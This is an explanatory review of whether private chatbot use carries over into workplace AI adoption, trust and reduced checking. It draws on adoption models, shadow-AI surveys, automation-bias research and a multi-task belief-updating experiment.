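# Personal chatbot use, workplace AI adoption and the checking of AI systems

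## The question and the terms it uses

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests written in ordinary language. Current chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. People can use the same product to plan a holiday at home and summarise a report at work. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Many people now try a chatbot privately before their employer offers them one. Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and management have studied some possible effects of this private use: whether it speeds adoption at work, whether it leads people to expect too much of the product there, and whether organisations then check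 it less than they should.

Suppose a contracts officer at a mid-sized company has used a chatbot at home for a year to plan trips, soften awkward emails and explain letters from her bank, and has noticed few mistakes. Her employer now asks her to use the same product to summarise supplier contracts and flag unusual clauses. The finance director asks her manager, who also uses it at home, whether the company should buy licences for the whole department. If it does, someone will have to test the product and monitor its output.

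### The four links

The worry about this situation is a chain of four claims:

1. Personal use of a chatbot leads to using it at work.
2. Beliefs about its accuracy that people form at home carry over to work tasks.
3. Those beliefs reduce checking.
4. Organisations buy and monitor AI systems on the same footing, relying on what their staff and managers already know of the product from private use.

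Each claim can be true or false regardless of the others. The contracts officer may never have used a chatbot at home, and may use one now only because her employer tells her to. She may use it daily but still think it is bad at contracts. She may overestimate how well it handles contracts, but work at a company that requires every summary to go to a lawyer who reads the original. Her manager may like the product at home but buy a competitor's because it costs less, though vendors say that consumer use speeds up their business sales.

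Evidence that one step leads to the next is therefore not evidence for the whole chain. For example, a company may never test its chatbot after buying it because it lacks the staff, regardless of whether its managers use chatbots in their own time. No known study follows the same people and organisation through all four steps, so any case for the whole chain has to combine separate studies of its parts.

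Researchers call this carrying over of beliefs "trust transfer". In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe it as the process by which trust in a familiar object shapes trust in a new one, even before any direct experience of the new one. They cite earlier work in which similarity between tasks strengthened the effect. If so, someone who has used a chatbot to explain a bank's letter should more readily trust AI at work to explain a supplier's contract than someone who has used a chatbot to plan a holiday.

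### Familiarity, habit, trust and reliance

Familiarity is acquaintance with a system gained by using it. It differs from knowing how the system works. The contracts officer can predict the tone of the chatbot's replies without knowing how often it misreads a termination clause. Habit is use that has become automatic. If she opens the chatbot before asking herself whether it suits the task, she is using it out of habit, which does not require any belief about its accuracy.

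Trust and reliance are easily confused. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much later work builds on, the engineers Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output. Lee and See connect the two using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only when circumstances allow. For example, a person may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add the wish to save time and curiosity about what the system can do as other reasons people rely on a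 system.

Suppose the contracts officer asks the chatbot for the notice period in a forty-page agreement, and it answers sixty days, citing clause 14.2. She trusts the system and fully expects the answer to be right, but she still checks the clause because a missed deadline would renew the contract for a year and looking takes half a minute. A colleague doesn't trust chatbots, which he thinks are unreliable, but he relies on the answer and pastes it in unread because he has four summaries due by noon.

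Real users also report both trusting a chatbot and checking its answers. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, found no detectable correlation between general trust and double-checking answers before acting on them (r = .01, where 0 means no linear relation and −1 means a perfect linear decrease in checking as trust rises). One respondent wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot when it had all the necessary data, and that they always checked its response. Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, most respondents were students, and people may overstate how often they check. When Pyae left out five respondents who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation moved to −.12, still too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. The survey makes a strong negative relation between trust and checking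 unlikely in this group, but does not rule out a weak one.

Both attitudes can exist inside one workplace. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) examines an AI search tool that a company's staff used for human resources questions, where a wrong answer can affect pay or leave. Employees checked the tool's answers, compared them with other sources and went back to older ways of getting answers when unsure. But one participant thought that "people are trusting AI too much".

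### Calibration and unwarranted trust

Whether that participant was right also depends on how good the tool was. Calibration is the match between how accurate a user thinks a system is on a task and how accurate it actually is.

Suppose the chatbot correctly answers 95 of every 100 questions the contracts officer asks at home, and finds the right notice period in 80 of every 100 supplier contracts. If she believes the figure is 95 in both places, she is well calibrated at home but 15 points too high at work, even though she has the same opinion of the product in both. A more sceptical colleague who guesses 85 for contracts is still 5 points too high. If the vendor then improves the product until it gets 97 contracts right, both of their original estimates are too low.

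Trust is unwarranted when belief exceeds accuracy on the task at hand. Lee and See call this overtrust. They use the term functional specificity for how much a person's trust varies between a system's functions. The contracts officer's trust has low functional specificity because it is a single figure of 95 for the whole system, which is why a belief that was sound for tasks at home exceeds the system's accuracy at work.

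A high level of trust does not show that anything is wrong. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, says that no score on a trust questionnaire, high or low, can establish good judgment without evidence that trust responds to performance and that the user's actions fit the risk. Lee and See report an older experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people monitored an automated system of constant reliability. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about "complacency" towards automation caught 53.4% of the system's failures, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but they say this explanation needs further study.

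A stricter test is based on where the trust came from. According to *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020), people always trust a system to keep to a particular "contract", such as giving correct answers on a certain kind of input. Their trust is warranted only if the system's real ability to keep that contract caused it. In the paper's example, a polished interface produces the trust, so making the model worse leaves the trust unchanged. The paper proposes measuring how much people trust the system, changing how good it is, and then measuring their trust again. The amount by which trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted.

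The two tests can give different results. If the contracts officer believes the product finds 95 notice periods in 100, and it does, her belief passes the test of accuracy. It may still fail the test of cause, because she formed it from experience with holiday plans and has never seen the product read a contract. Her experience at home would count as evidence about work only if both tasks depend on the same underlying ability. The test of accuracy is the one to use for judging whether she trusts the product too much today, but the test of cause is a better guide to what will happen when the task or the product changes.

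Both tests need somebody who can say which answers are correct. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have extended calibration to decisions where nobody can. Calibration suits problems whose options and outcomes are known in advance, such as the question about the notice period. It does not suit the question of whether the company should accept the supplier's cap on liability, because the answer depends on events nobody can foresee and on aims the company may revise as it negotiates. Benk and Sokol conclude that a gap between belief and accuracy no longer describes what may go wrong in such decisions, but they do not conclude that trust is irrelevant to them.

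### Overreliance and automation bias

Overreliance, like reliance, is a behavior. It means accepting output that the user should have checked or rejected. Ibrahim and colleagues use a narrower definition common in the field, under which a person overrelies by adopting a wrong output or delegating a task that should have stayed with a human. The first definition also covers the officer's colleague on a day when the unread summary happens to be correct.

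Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the usual definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". The bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. For example, the chatbot's list of unusual clauses leaves out an automatic price increase, and the officer, working from the list, never finds it. A commission error happens when a person follows wrong advice without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence. For example, the officer enters the chatbot's figure of sixty days when the contract gives ninety.

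An experiment from the 1990s shows why these errors need a name separate from overtrust. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students perform a simulated flying task with a joystick, a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the gauges. On six other events, the aid recommended something the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

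Yet the students estimated that the aid had notified them of about 81% of events, when the actual figure was 94%. Skitka asked for the estimates at the end, so errors noticed along the way may have lowered them, but nothing in the answers suggests that the students overestimated the aid. The aid also raised the total number of correct responses from 83.68 to 88.67 in 100, even though it led students to miss some events they would otherwise have noticed.

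This matters for the third link. If people check less whenever an aid is present, even one they underrate, then a drop in checking at work does not show that beliefs from home caused it. Effort is another candidate. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. (Whether experience with AI strengthens or weakens the bias is a further question, which other experiments address.)

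### Surveys, experiments and usage records

Evidence on the four links comes mostly from three kinds of study, and they differ in what they can show about cause.

Surveys reach many people and are the usual way to learn what users believe, but a survey taken at a single moment can only show which things occur together, not which came first. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, surveyed 934 adults and found that a respondent one standard deviation higher on trust reported using AI about 0.31 standard deviations more often, after adjustment for age, education and similar factors. Using AI may increase trust, trust may increase use, or something else, such as a job that rewards AI use, may increase both. Lai and colleagues' model treats use as the outcome of trust, while the chain from home to work requires trust to be the outcome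 of use. The same data would fit either direction.

The wording of questions can mislead too. A third of Lai and colleagues' overall trust score comes from statements such as "I would trust AI more if it gave its sources", which a sceptic could agree with. A questionnaire on trust also doesn't measure how accurate the system is. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) similarly objects that much research still measures trust as one general self-rating, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability. Interviews share the weaknesses of self-report but show more of people's reasoning. One of the 68 students and teachers Lai and colleagues interviewed used AI drafts unchanged for minor work but checked specialised answers against academic sources.

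Experiments provide the strongest evidence on cause because researchers assign conditions at random and can plant errors whose correct answers are known. A common measure is weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first estimates 40, sees the AI's figure of 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of a possible 20, a weight of 0.75. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such measures fit a single piece of advice better than a long conversation, in which the chatbot may have shaped the question itself. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust, since they have nothing to lose. Researchers also cannot easily assign people at random to a year of private use. Most experiments can show the effects of an hour with a system,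 and researchers must argue separately that habitual use has the same effects.

Usage records, such as chat logs and edit histories, show what people did during real work and can cover months. A researcher can use them to measure how much of a chatbot's draft survives into the final document, or how often users open a cited source. They do not record beliefs or checks made off screen. If the contracts officer reads clause 14.2 on paper, her log looks the same as her colleague's. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to any measure based on final results alone, because such a measure cannot distinguish a reasoned decision to accept an answer from blind compliance.

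Records support claims about cause only when something outside the users' control determines who gets the tool and when, as when a company gives it to one office in March and another in June. Otherwise, the people who chose to use it may already have differed from those who didn't. Companies also hold most of these records. Bengio and colleagues say the main gaps in knowledge about how AI affects people's judgment include limited access to real interaction data and a scarcity of studies that follow users over time.

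## How personal chatbot use enters the workplace

Long before chatbots, companies bought software that their staff declined to use. Information systems researchers built a series of models to explain who takes up a new program. Those models are relevant to the first step in the sequence, from using a chatbot at home to using it at work.

### What adoption models predict

In the Technology Acceptance Model, two beliefs shape a person's intention to use a system, which leads to use. Perceived usefulness is the belief that the system would improve one's job performance, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would take little effort. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, found in two studies that ease of use correlated with current use (r = .45) and future use (r = .59). Usefulness correlated more strongly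 with use in both studies. Davis also suggested that ease of use may affect use by making a program seem more useful.

The contracts officer knows from a year of using the chatbot at home that it is easy to use. She knows much less about its usefulness in Davis's sense, which is whether it would help her do her job. Planning trips has shown her that it writes clearly and follows instructions, but she has to guess whether it would help with a forty-page supplier agreement. Because usefulness is a stronger predictor of use than ease of use is, the model allows for someone who likes the chatbot at home and never opens it at the office. It also allows for a colleague who has never used a chatbot but wants one after watching a teammate finish a week's summaries in a morning.

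Venkatesh and other researchers later merged eight such models into one, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). It keeps usefulness and ease of use under other names and adds two outside influences: whether people who matter to the user think he or she should use the system, and whether the user has the resources and support to do so. In field studies that followed employees over time, UTAUT accounted for about 70% of the variation in their intentions to use a system and about 50% of the variation in their use. A year of private chatbot use does little to change either outside influence, because the officer's manager may still disapprove of chatbots or the company may still block them.

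A second version, UTAUT2, covers consumers and adds enjoyment, value for money and habit. Venkatesh, Thong and Xu (2012), in *Consumer Acceptance and Use of Information Technology*, tested it on 1,512 mobile internet users in Hong Kong. They asked about beliefs, habits and intentions first, and about use four months later. The additions raised the share of variation in use that the model accounted for from 40% to 52%. Use correlated at .49 with how automatic people had said their behaviour was, and at .42 with their stated intentions. Intention predicted use less strongly among people with longer experience.

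Habit can therefore carry private chatbot use into work without depending on any belief about the job, but only if the surroundings stay much the same, because they supply the cue. Venkatesh and colleagues describe two accounts of how habit works, and both have this requirement. When someone who habitually checks e-mail in taxis gets into one, the taxi either calls up a stored intention to check e-mail or triggers the action directly, with no intention involved.

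Whether the officer's habit carries over to work depends on what triggers it. If she turns to the chatbot when she has to answer an awkward message, she will meet that trigger several times a day at the office, whereas she won't meet it there at all if the trigger is sitting down with her tablet after dinner. A habit tied to one app on her own phone may also carry over more easily if she keeps using that app at work than if she has to switch to a different product behind a company login.

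In their Hong Kong survey, Venkatesh and colleagues measured continued use of one service by people who already used it, so the survey did not cover a move from personal to workplace use. They also dropped a factor from the original model, whether use is voluntary, because no employer tells consumers what to use. Where an employer requires a chatbot, staff will use it whether or not they have a habit from home.

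Many studies of this kind rely on people's own reports of how much they use a system. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* instead describes a test that recorded actual use of an email system. The chatbot surveys described below mostly rely on self-reports.

### Consumer technology at work before chatbots

Smartphones and web applications also moved from personal use into the workplace about fifteen years ago. In *IT Consumerization*, Harris, Ives and Junglas (2012) define the term as the adoption of consumer devices and applications by a company's workforce. They describe how employers wanted the business benefits of the tablets and apps that staff were bringing in, but also wanted to limit security risks and avoid running several tools for the same purpose.

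In *Consumer IT at Work*, Junglas, Goel and colleagues (2014) surveyed 529 employees to study which of them brought consumer technology into their jobs. They measured "IT empowerment", which is how much authority an employee assumes in using technology to control or improve parts of the job. Its four parts are the meaning people find in using technology, their competence with it, their freedom to choose how they use it, and its effect on their work. Empowerment strongly predicted how much consumer technology people adopted at work. Private use could plausibly build competence, but it is harder to see how it would give someone freedom to choose tools at the office, which depends partly on the job and the manager. For example, a senior analyst and a call-centre worker may use the same apps at home but have very different freedom to use them at work.

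The most detailed account, *IT Consumerization and the Transformation of IT Governance* (Gregory, Kaganer and colleagues, 2018), follows a single large global bank from 2013 to 2017 and reconstructs the five years before that. It draws on 39 interviews with 33 people. In 2002 the bank gave some employees BlackBerry phones that its IT department had locked down. After the iPhone appeared in 2007, a few employees began using their own technology because they found it more productive, and others saw this and asked for the same. One interviewee reasoned that people who keep electronic to-do lists in private life expect to have them at work too.

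That is close to the chain's first link, because people formed expectations as consumers and applied them as employees. The bank's IT managers found that they no longer controlled which technology people chose, and the bank eventually replaced its system for deciding who could select and run technology. But the BlackBerries had moved in the other direction, starting as company property and then entering private life. The evidence is also limited to one bank, and the researchers assumed that technology moves from home to work when they asked interviewees why employees bring consumer technology to work. Gregory and colleagues also found that customers put pressure on the bank because of expectations they had formed from their everyday technology, so some of the change would probably have come even if no employee had owned an iPhone.

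### Where chatbots resemble smartphones and where they differ

Chatbots have much of what the bank's staff liked about smartphones. They need little training, they are cheap or free, people can adapt them to their own way of working, and the ones people use at home are often better than what their employer provides. If those features brought smartphones into offices, they should bring in chatbots too.

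Chatbots are harder than phones for an employer to see and stop. The bank's IT staff could restrict a phone before connecting it to company systems, but an employee needs only a browser to use a chatbot. To get a summary of a contract, the officer also has to give the contract to the chatbot's provider, which may keep it and use it to train later models if the officer has a consumer account.

The other large difference concerns whether experience at home prepares anyone for work. A phone's calendar handles a board meeting just as it handles a dental appointment. A chatbot that explains a bank letter well may do worse with a supplier contract, partly because it lacks information that the officer takes for granted, such as which clauses her company always refuses. (How people's beliefs about its accuracy carry over is a separate question.)

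For *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals in the United States and Canada, including a radiologist, an accountant, a pharmacist and an animator, about this lack of context. The radiologist had asked about a middle-aged man and got answers about childhood diseases. A corporate researcher looking for doctors in Canadian nuclear medicine got physicists, who also have "Dr" before their names. A biologist complained that a chatbot kept recommending one laboratory technique because the biologist had once told it the technique was good.

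Developers try to solve such problems by storing more about each user, including past conversations and files. Moss and colleagues argue that this creates new problems, because stored facts go out of date and facts from separate parts of a person's life get mixed together (the "collapse" in the paper's title). A lawyer with two similar clients has to keep their affairs apart, but a chatbot that remembers both may mix them up. An account that the contracts officer has used at home for a year carries the same risk. Its memory contains details of her holidays and her correspondence with the bank, but nothing about her employer's standard terms.

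The people in the study managed by doing extra work. They kept a separate conversation for each project, used different products for different purposes, or asked only for a rough draft that they meant to rewrite. One physician had trained a personal chatbot to be blunt and irreverent, and used other tools made for doctors to look up treatments and summarise hospital stays. The physician's personal and work use required some of the same skill but otherwise had little in common.

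Moss and colleagues picked their 15 participants from 235 volunteers, partly because they used AI often. All had got past the barriers they described. The interviews show that a keen private user can meet barriers at work, but not how many people meet them and give up.

### How many people bring their own AI tools to work

The strongest claim for the first link comes from a survey by the software company Salesforce (2026), published in January. The polling firm YouGov questioned 2,132 full-time knowledge workers in Australia and New Zealand the previous September. Of these, 86% used AI in their personal lives, and 74% said that personal use had raised their confidence with AI at work. AAP's *Aussies are using AI at home but want rules at work* adds that 71% said it had improved their trust in the technology. In a similar Salesforce (2026) survey of 4,062 knowledge workers in Southeast Asia,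 published in April, the figures were 69% for confidence and 66% for trust.

Salesforce concludes from the Australian and New Zealand results that private experimentation is "the primary driver for professional adoption", but the answers don't support that. Respondents who said home use raised their confidence had to guess how confident they would be if they had never used AI at home, and people have no good way of knowing that. Confidence is also different from adoption, and ranking one driver first would require measuring the others. Salesforce sells AI agents to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in showing that staff are already eager to use AI. The survey included no one above middle management, so it reveals little about the executives who approve large purchases.

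Despite these objections, using AI at home probably helped some people at work. Most knowledge workers in Australia and New Zealand who answered believe it did, and it would be odd if all of them were wrong. Salesforce also says in *Three quarters of ANZ knowledge workers embrace AI agents* that much of this confidence developed outside the workplace and without formal support from employers.

Two other often-quoted figures come from a 2025 report by Project NANDA, a research group at MIT. According to *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025), the group found that only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while employees at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work. The second figure counts companies, not employees, so a firm of a thousand people may be included because a handful of them regularly use such tools.

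The evidence is also thin. NANDA's researchers reviewed about 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders. If the 40% came from the 52 organisations, and those were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. Senior leaders are also a poor source on personal chatbot use at work, because staff often hide it from them. The report does describe how employees become less patient with the rigid tools their companies supply as they get used to personal ones that suit them, which fits the bank's experience.

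In 2026, several organisations surveyed workers about shadow AI, the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval. Woollacott's *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (2026) reported the results of a study by the consultancy Deloitte in September. A notice on Business West's site gives a sample of 25,000 British workers for what is apparently the same study, which would make it by far the largest of these surveys. The careers site Resume Now surveyed 1,020 employees in May, and Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) reports the results alongside a figure from Okta, a company that sells identity security. Salesforce's *AI is widespread in Australian workplaces but fragmentation is holding back impact* gives results from a mid-2026 survey of 1,293 Australians. Deloitte Ireland published the results of its yearly survey in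 March as *Nearly two thirds (65%) of employees use free external GenAI in work* (2026).

| Survey | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte UK, in Woollacott | Using generative AI without the employer's knowledge | 31% |
| Deloitte UK, in Woollacott | Paying for at least one work tool themselves | 17% |
| Okta, in Human Resources Director | Using AI tools the employer hasn't approved | 52% |
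| Salesforce, Australia | Relying on unapproved tools, among workers who use AI | 56% |
| Deloitte Ireland | Using free external tools or paying for their own | 65% |
| Resume Now, in Human Resources Director | Using AI tools they found for themselves | 76% |

The shares range from 17% to 76% largely because the questions differ. For example, an employee who uses the free version of ChatGPT with her manager's approval has found her own tool but isn't hiding it. The Deloitte figure of 31% comes closest to measuring secret use, and it may be low, since people who hide something from an employer may also hide it from a pollster. Many of the British workers who kept quiet about their use feared that managers would conclude AI could do their jobs. Salesforce and Okta sell products to companies worried about unapproved tools, and Deloitte sells them advice, so each has some interest in a high number.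 Even so, the surveys together leave little doubt that at least a large minority of workers use AI tools their employers didn't provide.

This is weaker evidence for the first link than it looks, because a personal account at work doesn't show that personal use came first. Someone whose employer supplies no AI tools may open a free account to finish a report without ever having used a chatbot at home. In the Resume Now survey, 52% of workers said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. For many of them, bringing their own tools may have been the only way to use AI at work.

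### What employers' rules have to do with it

In *Chat First, Worry Later*, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work, apparently in early 2024. A little over half said that their organisation had no policy on generative AI, or none they knew of. People at organisations with a policy used ChatGPT for a modestly wider range of tasks than the others did (a standardised effect of .23). One might expect company rules to limit work use instead if habit from home were the main force behind it.

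The policies were mostly restrictions. The most common required staff to remove identifying details before entering data, and others barred personal information or limited use to certain departments. Nirschl and colleagues suggest that people feel safe trying things when they have rules to work within. Organisations with rules may also be the ones that took AI seriously early on, and so offered more encouragement of every kind. The researchers acknowledge that general privacy awareness in these organisations may explain part of the pattern.

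Among people whose employers had no policy, those with stronger privacy concerns used ChatGPT less often and for fewer purposes. Nirschl and colleagues detected no such relation among people whose employers had a policy, but that group was smaller (103 people against 121), and the relation may still be similar in both groups. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that private attitudes guide work use mostly where the employer gives no guidance.

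The study also found that participants often used ChatGPT with little understanding of what happened to the text they put into it. More than half used it at work several times a week or daily. On eleven true-or-false questions about how it stores and processes data, they got 36% right on average, with "unsure" counting as wrong. Nine in ten wrongly believed that the provider guaranteed to anonymise their personal information.

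### Whether home use causes work use

People who use AI at home are probably more likely to use it at work. That doesn't show that one causes the other, because the same kinds of people may do both.

A hypothetical company has 500 desk workers and 500 manual workers. Among desk workers, 80% use a chatbot at home and 70% use one at work. Among manual workers, the figures are 30% and 10%. Within each group, home use has no effect on work use, so home users are exactly as likely as their colleagues to use a chatbot at work. Across the whole company, however, 54% of home users use a chatbot at work, compared with 23% of everyone else. In a survey that ignored occupation, home users would therefore appear more than twice as likely to use AI at work, even though home use had no effect on anyone.

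Workers differ widely in how likely they are to adopt generative AI. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. After adjusting for occupation, industry, firm size and other factors, workers in their twenties were about 32 percentage points more likely to have adopted generative AI than those in their fifties. Workers with a four-year degree were 13 points more likely than those who had finished only high school. More motivated workers were also more likely to adopt it. A young, well-educated and motivated employee might well start using a chatbot at home and at work in the same month, for separate reasons.

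The Korean survey also shows that private use had not always carried over to work by the time workers responded. Of all workers, 63.5% had used generative AI for some purpose and 51.8% had used it for work, so nearly one in five of those who had ever used it had never used it for work. Some of the other four in five may have started at home and others at work, and some may never have used it at home. Suh and Oh's measures do not show which came first.

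Employers can also prompt people to use AI both at home and at work. In the Deloitte Ireland survey, the share of respondents whose employers encourage generative AI rose from 24% to 46% in about a year. An employee whose manager urges everyone to try AI may practise at home over the weekend and use it at work on Monday. In that case the encouragement explains both, and the practice at home may not have affected the use at work.

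Remote work may matter too. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) examines whether it leads companies to adopt generative AI, measured by how much they hire for AI skills. Companies choose whether to allow remote work, so a simple comparison could mislead. The study therefore uses an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts how much remote work a company does and should affect AI adoption only through that. It finds that remote work raises adoption, and that the effect also holds between different jobs within the same company. People who work from home also have private tools within reach and fewer people watching, so remote work could increase both personal and workplace use of AI while making the two hard to tell apart.

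Large surveys can adjust for many of these factors, but they can adjust for home use only if they measure it. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) uses survey data from more than 26,000 European workers who use a computer at work. Its analysis of how AI use relates to workers' tasks adjusts for age, education, occupation, industry, workplace size and even the use of wearable devices, but not for private chatbot use.

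Better evidence would come from a study that tracked people from before they used AI anywhere, or from an event that changed AI use at home without affecting work. No known study uses either approach. The closest is *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which uses browsing records from home devices in the United States between 2021 and 2024. Adopting generative AI led households to spend more time on leisure browsing but did not change their time on productive tasks. The study can identify effects at home because its records start before ChatGPT's release and show how much of each household's earlier browsing was of a kind that a chatbot could help with. It has no records of what the same people did at work.

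Linking those records to workplace data wouldn't be enough to show whether personal use leads to use at work. A household that often looked up programming questions in 2021 had good reason to adopt ChatGPT early, but it probably also contained a programmer, who would have found it useful at work anyway. A national block on a chatbot wouldn't help much either, since it would cut off offices as well as homes. A company could run a better test by giving a random half of its staff a personal subscription some months before introducing the same product at work, then comparing how quickly the two halves adopted it. Even then, some of the staff would take the subscription as a hint that their employer wanted them to use the product.

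## How beliefs about a chatbot's accuracy carry over to new tasks

The contracts officer already has an opinion of the chatbot from a year of private use when she opens it at work, and she has to judge from that experience how well it will handle supplier contracts. Several experiments are relevant to how people make such judgements, but none followed people from private use into a job.

### What a year of private use can teach

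The researchers Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divide trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust varies with the circumstances, such as how busy the person is or how much could go wrong. Learned trust comes from experience with the system. A year of using a chatbot at home mostly adds to the officer's learned trust, but the other two layers also affect what she expects when she opens her first contract.

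According to Sun and colleagues, the theory of trust transfer began in marketing and e-commerce research, where researchers asked whether people who trust one brand or institution will trust another they have never dealt with. The officer's case is slightly different because she may use exactly the same product at home and at work, with only the task being new. That should make transfer easier, since she doesn't have to decide whether two products are alike. It also makes it harder for her to notice that she should ask whether the two tasks are alike.

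Her experience is also a poor sample of what the chatbot can do. She asked it for things it could do easily, such as writing a packing list or making an email more polite. When it failed at a task, such as seating eighteen relatives at a wedding, she stopped giving it that task, so most of her later experience came from tasks it did well. Little depended on the answers, so she rarely had reason to check them. She noticed mistakes mainly when events contradicted the chatbot, as when she found a museum shut that it had said was open, and she never found out about any mistakes it made in describing the museum's history.

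She could therefore end up too confident in the chatbot's accuracy on contracts in two ways. She may carry over a high opinion of it that doesn't apply to contracts, or she may go on missing its errors once she starts using it for them. Most experiments have studied the first.

### One assistant, three tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) ran the most direct test, reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They recruited 240 US adults online and gave each of them three kinds of task with help from what looked like a single AI assistant: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers wrote the assistant's answers in advance so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each participant completed ten rounds of each task (7,200 rounds in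 all), and the order of the tasks varied at random between participants.

Before each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they thought the assistant was to get the next answer right. In every round, they either answered the question themselves or let the assistant answer for them. They then saw the correct answer, the assistant's answer and their own if they had given one, and rated the assistant's chances again. They could earn a bonus of up to £3, depending on how well they did.

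Participants' beliefs about the assistant's accuracy carried over from one task to the next. Those who finished a task with a belief 10 points higher than others' started the next task about 3 points higher in the researchers' main analysis, and about 4 points higher in a simpler one. Among participants who had finished the previous task with the same belief, starting beliefs for grammar, travel and pictures differed by less than 3 points on average, although the assistant's real accuracy on these tasks ranged from 30% to 90%. People apparently had almost no idea which of the tasks an AI system would do badly.

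A 10-point higher belief in the assistant's accuracy also raised the odds of a participant letting it answer by about a fifth. People who were confident in their own ability let it answer less often. Belief and reliance were more closely related here than in the surveys of trust and checking, perhaps because participants had only two options and could not accept an answer and then verify it.

The headline figure of 3 to 4 points, however, also includes the effect of people's general optimism about AI. People who are optimistic whatever happens will give high numbers at the end of one task and again at the start of the next, even if they learned nothing in between. Disposition had a large effect in this experiment, where one extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation went with a starting belief about 8 points higher.

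In their appendix, Biswas and colleagues compare each participant only with themselves, which removes such stable differences. The carry-over then falls from 3 points in 10 to 0.4, which they could not distinguish from zero. This analysis probably errs in the other direction, because each person contributes only two transitions. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high belief will tend to finish it high as well. Their starting belief on the third task will then tend to look like a drop, which pulls the estimate down even if carry-over is real.

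A third analysis avoids both problems by using the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task, which depended on the random task order rather than on people's temperament. Each additional point of accuracy raised the next starting belief by 0.088 points. At that rate, a previous task where the assistant was right 90% of the time would raise the next starting belief by about 5 points more than one where it was right 30% of the time. This may understate the effect, because everyone who reached the third task had already seen the assistant do both of the other tasks, and only the order differed.

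Experience with one task therefore seems to shift expectations for the next, though probably by less than the headline figure suggests. If a survey found that people who trust chatbots at home also trust them at work, it would be similarly hard to separate the effect of experience from that of temperament.

### How quickly people correct a mistaken belief

If the officer starts with too high an opinion of the assistant, she may still correct it as she works. Biswas and colleagues measured how fast participants did this by comparing them with the Beta-Binomial model, a standard rule for learning from successes and failures. The model treats a person's starting belief as if it came from answers they had already seen. Someone who believes the assistant is right 80% of the time, with a belief as strong as ten answers would produce, is treated as having seen eight right answers and two wrong ones.

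Each new answer changes the belief by

Δb = (f − m) / (n₀ + t)

Here f is 1 if the new answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, m is the belief just before that answer, n₀ is the strength of the starting belief measured in answers, and t is the number of new answers seen so far, including this one. Each new answer moves the belief a fraction of the way towards f, and that fraction shrinks as the number of answers grows.

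For the person above, a wrong first answer lowers the belief by 80/11, or about 7 points, to 73%. A right first answer raises it by only 20/11, or about 2 points, because the person expected a right answer. If the belief is still 80% before the tenth answer, a wrong answer then lowers it by only 4 points.

Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule prescribes (0.52 of the step in the main analysis, and 0.47 to 0.49 in others). In the example, the wrong first answer would take them from 80% to 76%. The researchers had measured the strength of each person's starting belief by asking what they would think after one right answer and after one wrong one, so people updated about half as much as their own hypothetical answers implied. Many people gave hypothetical answers that made no sense, such as a belief that fell after a success, and the main analysis uses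 only the 3,430 updates for which the answers passed strict checks. Errors in measuring the strength of a belief tend to make updates look smaller than they are, so the true figure may be somewhat above one half.

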